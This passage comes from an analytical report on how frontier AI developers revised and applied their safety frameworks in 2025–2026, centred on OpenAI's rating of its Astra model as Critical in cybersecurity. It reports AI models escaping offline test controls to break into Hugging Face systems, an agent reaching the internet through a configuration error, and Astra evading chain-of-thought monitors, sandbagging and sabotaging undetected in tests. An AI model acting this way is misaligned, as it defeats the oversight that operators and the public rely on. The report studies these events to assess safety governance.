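| Critical cyber ability | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or novel attacks from start to finish | Zero-day exploits in "many" well-protected critical systems, or the same novel attacks | Tighter |
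| Critical AI research ability | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the risk scores | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Looser |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on the safeguards | Looser |

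OpenAI said it made the revision because better reasoning methods let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up. It also expected its models to become dangerous soon. Until then they had been safe because their abilities were limited, and the Beta focused more on measuring danger than on protecting against it.

Two detailed criticisms appeared soon afterwards. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new text clearly better organised but "totally inadequate", especially on misaligned models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the new version was a step backwards overall, though he credited OpenAI with stating its intentions plainly.

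### Releasing a High model

Under the Beta, staff scored each model twice in every category, before and after adding safeguards. A model that scored High at first could still go on sale if the second score was Medium or lower. Version 2 dropped the second score. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its actual work.

Mowshowitz called the new release rule "a rather large retreat" but conceded that it made little functional difference, since both versions let OpenAI sell a dangerous model if it had enough protections. AI Lab Watch considered the new approach to misuse sounder because the old method gave a low risk score to a protected model that refused plainly worded dangerous questions, even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer them.

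But OpenAI also gave up a fixed standard. Under the Beta, a model was Medium in cybersecurity if it made attackers markedly more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. An outsider could at least ask whether a model with safeguards was more dangerous than that. Version 2 does not define "sufficiently", and AI Lab Watch pointed out that the same phrase would fit any level of danger.

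The Safeguards Report is meant to fill this gap. It must list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and makes a recommendation. OpenAI has promised to publish information about the safeguards on High models, but has not promised to publish the report itself. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its two kinds of report parallel those in Anthropic's policy, which lends some support to Anthropic's claim that it influenced its rivals.

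### The risks that OpenAI stopped tracking

Under the Beta, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in Version 2, arguing that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole and that persuasion does not meet its new criteria. It now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

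Mowshowitz objected that the last criterion works badly here, because people under the influence of a very persuasive model might not want to undo the harm. AI Lab Watch, another critic of OpenAI, thought the company was right to drop the category, which was the most conspicuous deletion, but was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

OpenAI also split up the old category of model autonomy. AI self-improvement became a tracked risk, while a model's ability to survive and copy itself became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds because it considered its account of the danger too immature to support them. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was advancing too fast to be left in a research category.

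The new Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than the old one. One way to cross it is to produce new generations of models at five times the 2024 pace, or about one every four weeks, for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that if "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three more generations by the time it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold, which he concluded was far too late to be useful. OpenAI can also rely on an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, but he thought that bar was extremely high too.

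A High rating in self-improvement requires only stronger security, not safeguards against misuse or misalignment before release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Astra needs the misuse and misalignment safeguards anyway because it is also rated Critical in cybersecurity, but a model that was good at AI research and poor at hacking would not need them.

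The revision made the Critical level in cybersecurity easier to reach. One part of the Beta's definition required a model to develop exploits for all software projects, which hardly any model could do. The revision changed "all" to "many". Mowshowitz regarded the cyber thresholds as essentially unchanged, but this change became important with Astra.

### Promises about checking

In the Beta, OpenAI said that independent auditors would check its risk scores and the safeguards behind them. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI ignored that commitment. Version 2 leaves outside testing to the company's judgment, wording that AI Lab Watch called "weaker but more honest". The Beta also required a monthly report to the leadership and the board, while Version 2 lets a board committee request reports but sets no schedule.

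Version 2 gave employees the right to ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and it requires OpenAI to investigate their complaints about violations. Neither critic thought the internal checks would stop a determined chief executive. Mowshowitz wanted four separate bodies to have a veto over releases, but both versions give that power only to the board.

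OpenAI published version 2 just before it released its o3 model, and Mowshowitz was uneasy about the timing. But there is little sign that OpenAI needed the change to release o3. OpenAI said in version 2 that its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology and hacking, even without safeguards.

### Two disputed releases

On April 14, 2025, the day before version 2 came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. When critics objected, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

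OpenAI did not promise in the Beta to publish a system card for every model, so it broke no explicit rule. When it announced version 2 a day later, the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It listed six earlier products for which it had done so, not including GPT-4.1. But neither version defines a frontier model. Version 2 gives o1 and o3 as examples and lets the Safety Advisory Group settle doubtful cases, so OpenAI decides which releases its promise covers.

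The second dispute is more serious because it involves the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, and the group argued that OpenAI lacked them.

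OpenAI denied any violation. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Version 2's requirement does not make long-range autonomy a condition. The phrase appears only in the accompanying description of the risk, where OpenAI explains how a model skilled at hacking might escape the company's controls. Version 2 also lets OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it cannot act on its own, but OpenAI must establish this in a Safeguards Report and cannot use it as a reason to skip the safeguards process. The wording of the requirement therefore favours the Midas Project, though the description of the risk makes OpenAI's account of its intentions believable.

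AI Lab Watch pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025, writing that it could not tell whether the safeguards depended on autonomy. OpenAI then had ten months to clarify the sentence before it first applied, and a minor revision would have been enough. Because the company rarely revised its policy, the ambiguity remained, and nobody outside OpenAI could say with confidence what the rule required.

### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

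OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6 and published it the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that, based on internal tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What version 2 required |
|---|---|---|
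| August 7 | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements; monitored all uses of Astra as an agent | Start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold; protect models forecast to reach Critical during development |
| August 18 | Kept many Astra tasks and its largest planned training run on hold; promised to go beyond the current framework | The same; OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical |
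| August 28 | Restarted the large training run, for future versions of Astra | Sufficient safeguards during development |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release | No further development without specified Critical safeguards; a review by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by the leadership |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra | Publish the scope and results of the tests, the reasons for the release and information on the safeguards |

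The strictest clause in OpenAI's version 2 requires the company to halt development until it works out which protections "would meet a Critical standard". The document describes such standards for High models over several pages but has none for Critical ones. A literal reader might have expected all work on Astra to stop on August 7.

OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This narrower pause can be defended on two grounds. First, OpenAI had so far concluded only that Astra might be Critical. Second, the clause calls for OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, and the company may have treated its new security requirements as that standard.

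On September 1, OpenAI said the safeguards for a model like Astra had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for well-protected critical systems or attacking such systems from start to finish. The safeguards also had to detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. These goals are reasonable, but OpenAI published them in the same post where it declared that Astra met them, so outsiders had no chance to question the standard before the company applied it.

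### How strong the case for a Critical rating was

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs code in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

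In work led by human experts, Astra also escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and ran commands on the host computer. It combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and to flaws of every severity, but OpenAI's public account describes in detail only a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these were too few to justify the rating. That argument would have been easier under the 2023 wording, "all software projects", although the other half of that definition, on novel attacks, might have applied to Astra. To its credit, OpenAI applied its threshold cautiously when a narrow reading would have let it avoid the rating.

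### The evidence on Astra's safeguards

OpenAI relied first on Astra's refusals to stop malicious users. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 different jailbreaks would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

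Real attempts are not independent, and a successful one still has to get past other defences. Separate classifiers look for signs of an attack, investigators search for abusive accounts, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. For the worst attacks, this restriction may matter more than the refusal rate. The September 1 post gave no figure for how well the layers worked together and left the details to the system card.

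By September 1, OpenAI had said it believed the safeguards were sufficient, but it was still running a new round of attacks on them. It released the model two days later. By then, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed new rounds of automated attacks as complete. A late failure could in principle have changed the decision to release, but OpenAI would have had little time to fix it in those two days.

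OpenAI's tests for misalignment gave mixed results. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left tempting chances to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious warnings as Sol.

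But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before answering, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that Astra had been told to hide in these tests, and that it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

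Version 2 suggests this kind of test to show that oversight works. Testers train or imitate a hostile model and check that the monitors catch it at a high rate. Astra's results are poor evidence that oversight works. Version 2 lets OpenAI rely on other claims instead, such as that the model reliably follows instructions, and Astra's good behaviour in tests supports those. AI Lab Watch had criticised this option in 2025, arguing that a model with hidden aims could behave well in every test and act on them only after release. Nothing suggests that Astra has such aims, but OpenAI's case for its safety depended heavily on the kind of evidence least able to reveal them.

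### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI announced its conclusion with "we believe" and named no person or group. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive or a delegate should have made the decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee could have reviewed. Neither September post confirms that these steps took place, although that is not evidence that OpenAI skipped them.

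On August 7 OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra's capabilities. Those tests would help establish how dangerous the model was, but not whether its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders did take part in attacks on the safeguards, but OpenAI did not say that any of them had approved the release. On November 16, more than ten weeks after Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first programme of outside assessors working inside its offices.

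The Beta includes an almost identical case among its example scenarios, in which staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees to stop training until safeguards are ready, and an outside audit confirms that they work before development resumes. In August 2026 the warning came from tests on an existing model, and OpenAI announced no such audit. AI Lab Watch had complained in 2025 that version 2 hardly mentioned forecasting. A forecast six months ahead would have given OpenAI time to write and publish a Critical standard before it needed one.

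### Two causes of delay

Much of OpenAI's slowdown that summer was unrelated to the Critical threshold. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

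Version 2 offered little protection against such an incident. It required safeguards against misaligned High cyber models in "large-scale internal deployment", and a test of a research model does not clearly count. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the protections on its public products, which were stronger than those it was using on its own research, would have prevented the breach.

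In response to this incident, OpenAI immediately stopped research tasks that ran code or could reach the internet through tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, which is the best-known pause. OpenAI would have had strong reasons to do both without a scaling policy.

OpenAI took other measures because of the Critical threshold. After August 7, it paused Astra tasks that did not meet the stricter security requirements, and many were still on hold eleven days later. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests. OpenAI explicitly linked the extended monitoring to its finding that Astra might be Critical.

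The cause of the pause in the large training run is less clear. On August 18 OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both the incident and the Astra finding. On September 1 it said it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it raised the security requirements for their training environment. The incident and the finding probably both contributed. OpenAI restarted the run four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, but version 2's duty to protect models during development already covered models forecast to reach that level. The company said it restarted the run because the new requirements were by then in place.

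### A working gate, or one that OpenAI opened for itself

The case for the framework is that it changed what OpenAI did. Staff tested Astra against a threshold written 16 months earlier, reported an unwelcome result within a day and stopped work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI said its research faced "great cost and delays", though the July incident was partly responsible. Nobody outside the company could have forced it to disclose the finding so early. Once the finding was public, OpenAI could hardly have released Astra with its old protections.

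The 27 days do not prove carelessness either, since a well-prepared company should be able to meet its own requirements quickly. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards with each major release since February, and version 2 expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards.

The case against the framework is that OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it, set the standard for the safeguards, tested them and approved the result. It did not publish the standard beforehand or name the person who approved the release. Mowshowitz had predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would respond to dangerous abilities by adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway, and it did. Defenders of the framework can fairly answer that version 2 did not promise anything else.

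OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release but did not give the original launch date, so it is unclear how long the threshold delayed the release. The delay may have been about a week if OpenAI had planned to release Astra in late August, or more than three weeks if it had planned to release it on August 10.

There is therefore stronger evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI's safeguards than that it constrained the decision to release. In August, OpenAI built and applied protections that it tied to a specific level in its policy, and it accepted some delay to do so. But this doesn't show that the framework could have kept Astra off the market if the safeguards had needed six more months, because OpenAI's leadership could have decided that weaker ones were enough. The Safeguards Report would be the best evidence on this point, especially if it recorded a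 failed test that postponed the launch.

### After the release

OpenAI stopped work again within weeks. On September 20, a research agent used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it fixed the error, EconoTimes reported.

The episode tested the monitoring rules OpenAI had announced in August. Monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If this warning had the highest priority, the response took far longer than the 30 minutes the August rules allowed. The later 11-day shutdown showed more restraint, though OpenAI attributed it to the security gap, not to a capability threshold.

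OpenAI also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions suggest that the caution in August was not an isolated case. But like Anthropic's measures in November, they were based largely on standards that the company had not written into its scaling policy.

### The rewrite that OpenAI has promised

On August 18 OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It described the next step on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices" but did not make clear whether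 this would be a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

On November 18, OpenAI published the fullest account so far of how it manages risk from training to release. The account divides a model's life into three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
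- When employees start to use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, it runs further tests, reviews warnings from internal use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

These reviews would fill a large gap in version 2, whose strictest duties depend on a model's capability rating. A review at each stage would apply to a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, even if no one had rated it Critical. According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. This wording doesn't establish whether the group examined any particular release.

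The November post does not amend the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra that month under the same three categories and two levels as before. The stage reviews are therefore current practice but not part of the framework, and OpenAI could relax them without issuing a new version of it. The framework also still has no safeguard standard for the Critical level, three months after a Critical model went on sale.

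OpenAI may not be free to set all of these rules itself. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of lacking proper safeguards and obstructing state investigations into hacks by its agents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). It covers at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and it asks for a court order requiring safeguards. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, that order would bind OpenAI until a court changed it.

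## Revisions and releases at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies

Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its Frontier Safety Framework over three revisions, while Anthropic and OpenAI loosened important parts of their policies. But Google started from weaker promises, and it still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Its reporting has improved since 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a model card. xAI missed its own deadline for a finished policy and reported on Grok 4 six weeks after launching it. Most other developers had published at most one version of a policy by the end of 2025, and the leading Chinese companies had published none.

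### What Google DeepMind changed

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | A recommended security level for each Critical Capability Level | Tightening |
| 2.0 | No general release of a model past a misuse level until a governance body approves a safety case | Tightening |
| 2.0 | A first approach to deceptive alignment | Tightening, but exploratory |
| By 3.0 | Autonomy no longer a risk area of its own | Loosening, partly offset |
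| 3.0 | A critical level for harmful manipulation | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Safety cases for large-scale internal use of models past an AI research level | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Sharper definitions of the critical levels | Clarifying, possibly loosening |
| 3.0 | Written criteria for accepting risk | Clarifying |
| 3.1 | Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones | Tightening |
| 3.1 | Stronger recommended security for the misuse levels | Tightening |
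| 3.1 | Internal-use rule applies to "high-risk" use, not large-scale use | Mixed |
| 3.1 | Some small private releases may skip the full capability assessment | Loosening |
| 3.1 | Google may reset an alert threshold after a model reaches it | Loosening |
| 3.1 | Governance section and glossary | Clarifying |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and set out a range of possible safeguards for each. Version 2.0 turned some of these into a procedure. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that once a model passed a misuse level, staff would build safeguards for it and write a safety case for them. Google would release the model generally only if a governance body approved the case. This approval is the framework's main check on release, and Google has kept it in some form since.

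The security levels leave Google some discretion. Google presented them as recommendations for the whole field, and under versions 3.0 and 3.1 it can accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies do for similar models.

Deceptive alignment is the danger that an AI system will deliberately undermine human control. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google proposed to detect when a model became capable of the reasoning needed to do this, and to use automated monitors to watch for such reasoning. It acknowledged that monitoring would probably not be enough for more capable models, and it had no replacement ready. This part of the framework also set no conditions for going ahead with a model. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the misalignment levels were still "for illustration only", with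 no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

### Manipulation and internal use in version 3.0

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google still calls the level exploratory, but the two companies reached opposite conclusions that year about whether a scaling policy should cover much the same danger.

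Version 3.0 also extended the safety case to some internal uses. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that a model that can greatly speed up AI research may do harm before release, because staff are likely to build it into the development of other models. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face ten months later supports this reasoning, since it began in an internal test. However, Google's rule would have applied only if the model had passed a capability level for AI research.

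Google also said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. This may have loosened the policy, because a narrower definition applies to fewer models. The tracked levels in version 3.1 later covered some of the lesser harms.

### Version 3.1: an earlier warning and three quiet exceptions

A Tracked Capability Level marks the point where a model could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. Google therefore now has to decide whether the risk from misalignment is acceptable. One way Google can accept the risk is by judging that the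 model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Like OpenAI's case for Astra, that argument depends heavily on how a model behaves during testing.

A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security. It also calls both tracked levels vague, because Google doesn't explain where significant harm from a weapon ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level.

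The stronger security standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminals. Google's examples include background checks, teams devoted to insider risk, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. By contrast, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 protection against insiders eleven months earlier. Google recommends even higher security levels for models that speed up or automate AI research.

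Three other changes give Google more room.

- Version 3.0 required a risk assessment before the first external deployment of any new frontier model. Version 3.1 lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk on the assumption that the model has reached a level.
- Google may now move an alert threshold, the alarm below a critical level, after a model sets it off, provided that it judges the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the critical level.
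- The rule on internal use now covers "high-risk" uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. Ten engineers automating AI research would fall under the new rule and might have escaped the old one. Thousands of employees using the same model for ordinary coding would probably have fallen under the old rule and may escape the new one.

All three have sensible uses. A company should be able to send a model to a few outside testers before it finishes its own tests, and a badly placed alarm is not useful. But Google's six-entry changelog for version 3.1 mentions none of them specifically. The GovAI review noted that this was the only version without a press release. Google instead added a short note to its post from the previous September.

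The new governance section is three sentences long. Google says it has clearly assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns, but it doesn't name any role or committee. The GovAI reviewer wanted to know who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI answer at least the first question in their policies.

Google's framework may be more legally binding than its rivals' policies. The reviewer found no sign that Google had written a separate document to comply with California's SB 53. If the framework serves that purpose, the state can enforce it directly.

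### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, seven weeks after version 2.0 of the framework, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card until April 16. It told reporters who asked about the delay that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The card was short, and critics complained that it contained too little safety information. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, Google still promised the detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available, which happened in June.

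Google does not appear to have broken its framework. In version 2.0, it promised a safety case before general availability, so the rule did not cover a release that Google called experimental, however many people were using the model. The framework also does not require Google to publish a report on each model. Even under version 3.1, Google only "aims" to inform governments if a model that has passed a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public. Critics therefore relied on promises Google had made elsewhere, including the Seoul commitments.

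The experimental label would be less useful today because, since version 3.0, Google has tied its risk assessment to a model's first external deployment, whatever the company calls the release. Version 3.1 exempts small private releases but not models open to the public. Google did not link the version 3.0 change to the dispute, but the change tightened the rule where the 2025 release had shown it to be weak.

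Google shows little sign of timing its revisions to suit its launches. Version 2.0 came out a day before Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available, but it mainly added requirements. Version 3.0 preceded Gemini 3 Pro by 57 days, and version 3.1 preceded the first release of Gemini 4 by more than five months.

### What Google has reported about its thresholds

Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a model might reach the critical level in the following months. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported early in 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and that its safeguards remained active.

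Google describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. A year of rapid progress after a model reaches an alert threshold, without any reaching the critical level, suggests either that the threshold was set too early or that the critical level is harder to reach than Google expected. Version 3.1 lets Google correct the alert thresholds, but a clearer account of how far each model is from the critical level would be more useful to outsiders.

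Google's reports have become much more detailed. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was a separate document about the framework's risk areas, published the same month as the model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It assesses the model against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, with a section on independent outside testing for each. It also covers the model's resistance to jailbreaks and the possibility that it detected the weapons tests and deliberately underperformed.

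Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, but people remained involved. These findings correspond to the framework's two AI research levels. A model reaches the lower level when Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the higher level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI, at about the same cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and Google would cross the threshold much earlier if it means a single team.

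Google's lower level is based on past progress, while Anthropic also counts progress it expects, so the two companies could report different answers even if they were in similar positions.

### Two models for defenders first

On September 30, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon outside the company only to selected cybersecurity teams. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that Google considered a phased release necessary for a model this capable. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access scheme and still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

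The general release followed on October 13, announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained Google's approach to safety on the same day. By publishing this explanation along with the model, Google did better than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google repeated the pattern two weeks later. On October 28, Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) presented the next model as Google's strongest, with leading cybersecurity skills. Cornelißen (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) reported that only some defenders could use it at first, and that Google did not say when others would get access. Developers and consumers got it on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

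The defenders belong to Google's Fairwind programme, which had more than 650 member organisations by the end of September. It is meant for governments, large technology platforms and operators of critical services such as hospitals and power grids. Members must pass a background check, give access only to their own security teams, keep logs and use logins that resist phishing. These conditions matter because members get a version of Argon without its safeguards against hacking. The restricted release therefore reached fewer people but gave them more dangerous abilities.

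It is uncertain whether the framework caused either restriction. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's has a critical level for cyberattacks, and it treats a limited release as one way to lower the risk. But the reasons Riley reported would apply to any strong model, whether or not it had crossed a level. Both restrictions also lasted 13 days, which fits a standard launch schedule at least as well as two separate decisions to wait for safeguards to pass their tests.

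### Meta

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario.

These rules are blunter than Google's, but the word "uniquely" weakens the stricter one. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario. The word can therefore work like OpenAI's competitor clause, but Meta, unlike OpenAI, does not have to announce that it is relying on it.

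Two months later, Meta released the first Llama 4 models with downloadable weights. The model card briefly described tests for weapons and cyber risks, but Meta did not publish a separate report comparing the results with its thresholds. Good evidence before release is especially important for such models because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

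Meta changed its approach in April 2026 with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release. It tested the model under a revised policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which is stricter at least in scope because it also covers loss of control over AI systems.

### xAI

xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 that applied only to future models it was not yet developing, and promised a finished version within three months. The deadline passed in May without one. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 with neither a finished policy nor a model card.

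Both documents came out on August 20. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives results for the versions "now available to our customers". xAI may have run some of the tests before the launch, but for six weeks nobody outside the company could see whether it had. xAI did better with its next release. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, states that xAI tested a nearly final version of the model before release for misuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous knowledge.

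The finished policy was stricter than the draft because it applied to models already on sale and set numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests for forbidden information, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check these limits more easily than Google's judgments about acceptable risk. But the limit on dishonesty is lenient, and a low score on MASK does not show that people could control a highly capable model.

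### Developers with one version or none

By December 2025, METR had recorded no revision at Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 or Cohere. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had not published a policy by then. It signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, so it must give European officials a safety framework, even if the public cannot read it.

None of the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison is Chinese. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies made a domestic pledge that covers safety testing, data security and transparency but sets no capability thresholds.

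The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. The framework shows that Chinese researchers accept the if-then approach, but it does not bind the Chinese companies whose models people around the world download.

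### The companies compared

Google's threshold finding below is only an early warning, so it is not equivalent to the others. "None known" means that there is no known public statement, which is weaker evidence when a company publishes little.

| Company | Latest known version | Direction of last major revision | Thresholds declared reached | Release delayed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting (3.0) | AI research threshold, November 2026 | Mythos Preview restricted in April 2026; training delayed and general releases of new advanced models paused in November |
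| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Mostly looser | Critical for cybersecurity (Astra, September 2026); High for self-improvement (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Astra delayed by an unknown period; its strongest hacking abilities restricted |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Mostly tighter (3.0) | Cyber alert threshold, below the critical level (Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026) | Argon and Carbon each restricted to defenders for 13 days |
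| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Wider in scope | None known | None known |
| xAI | Finished policy, August 2025 | Tighter than the draft | None known | None known |
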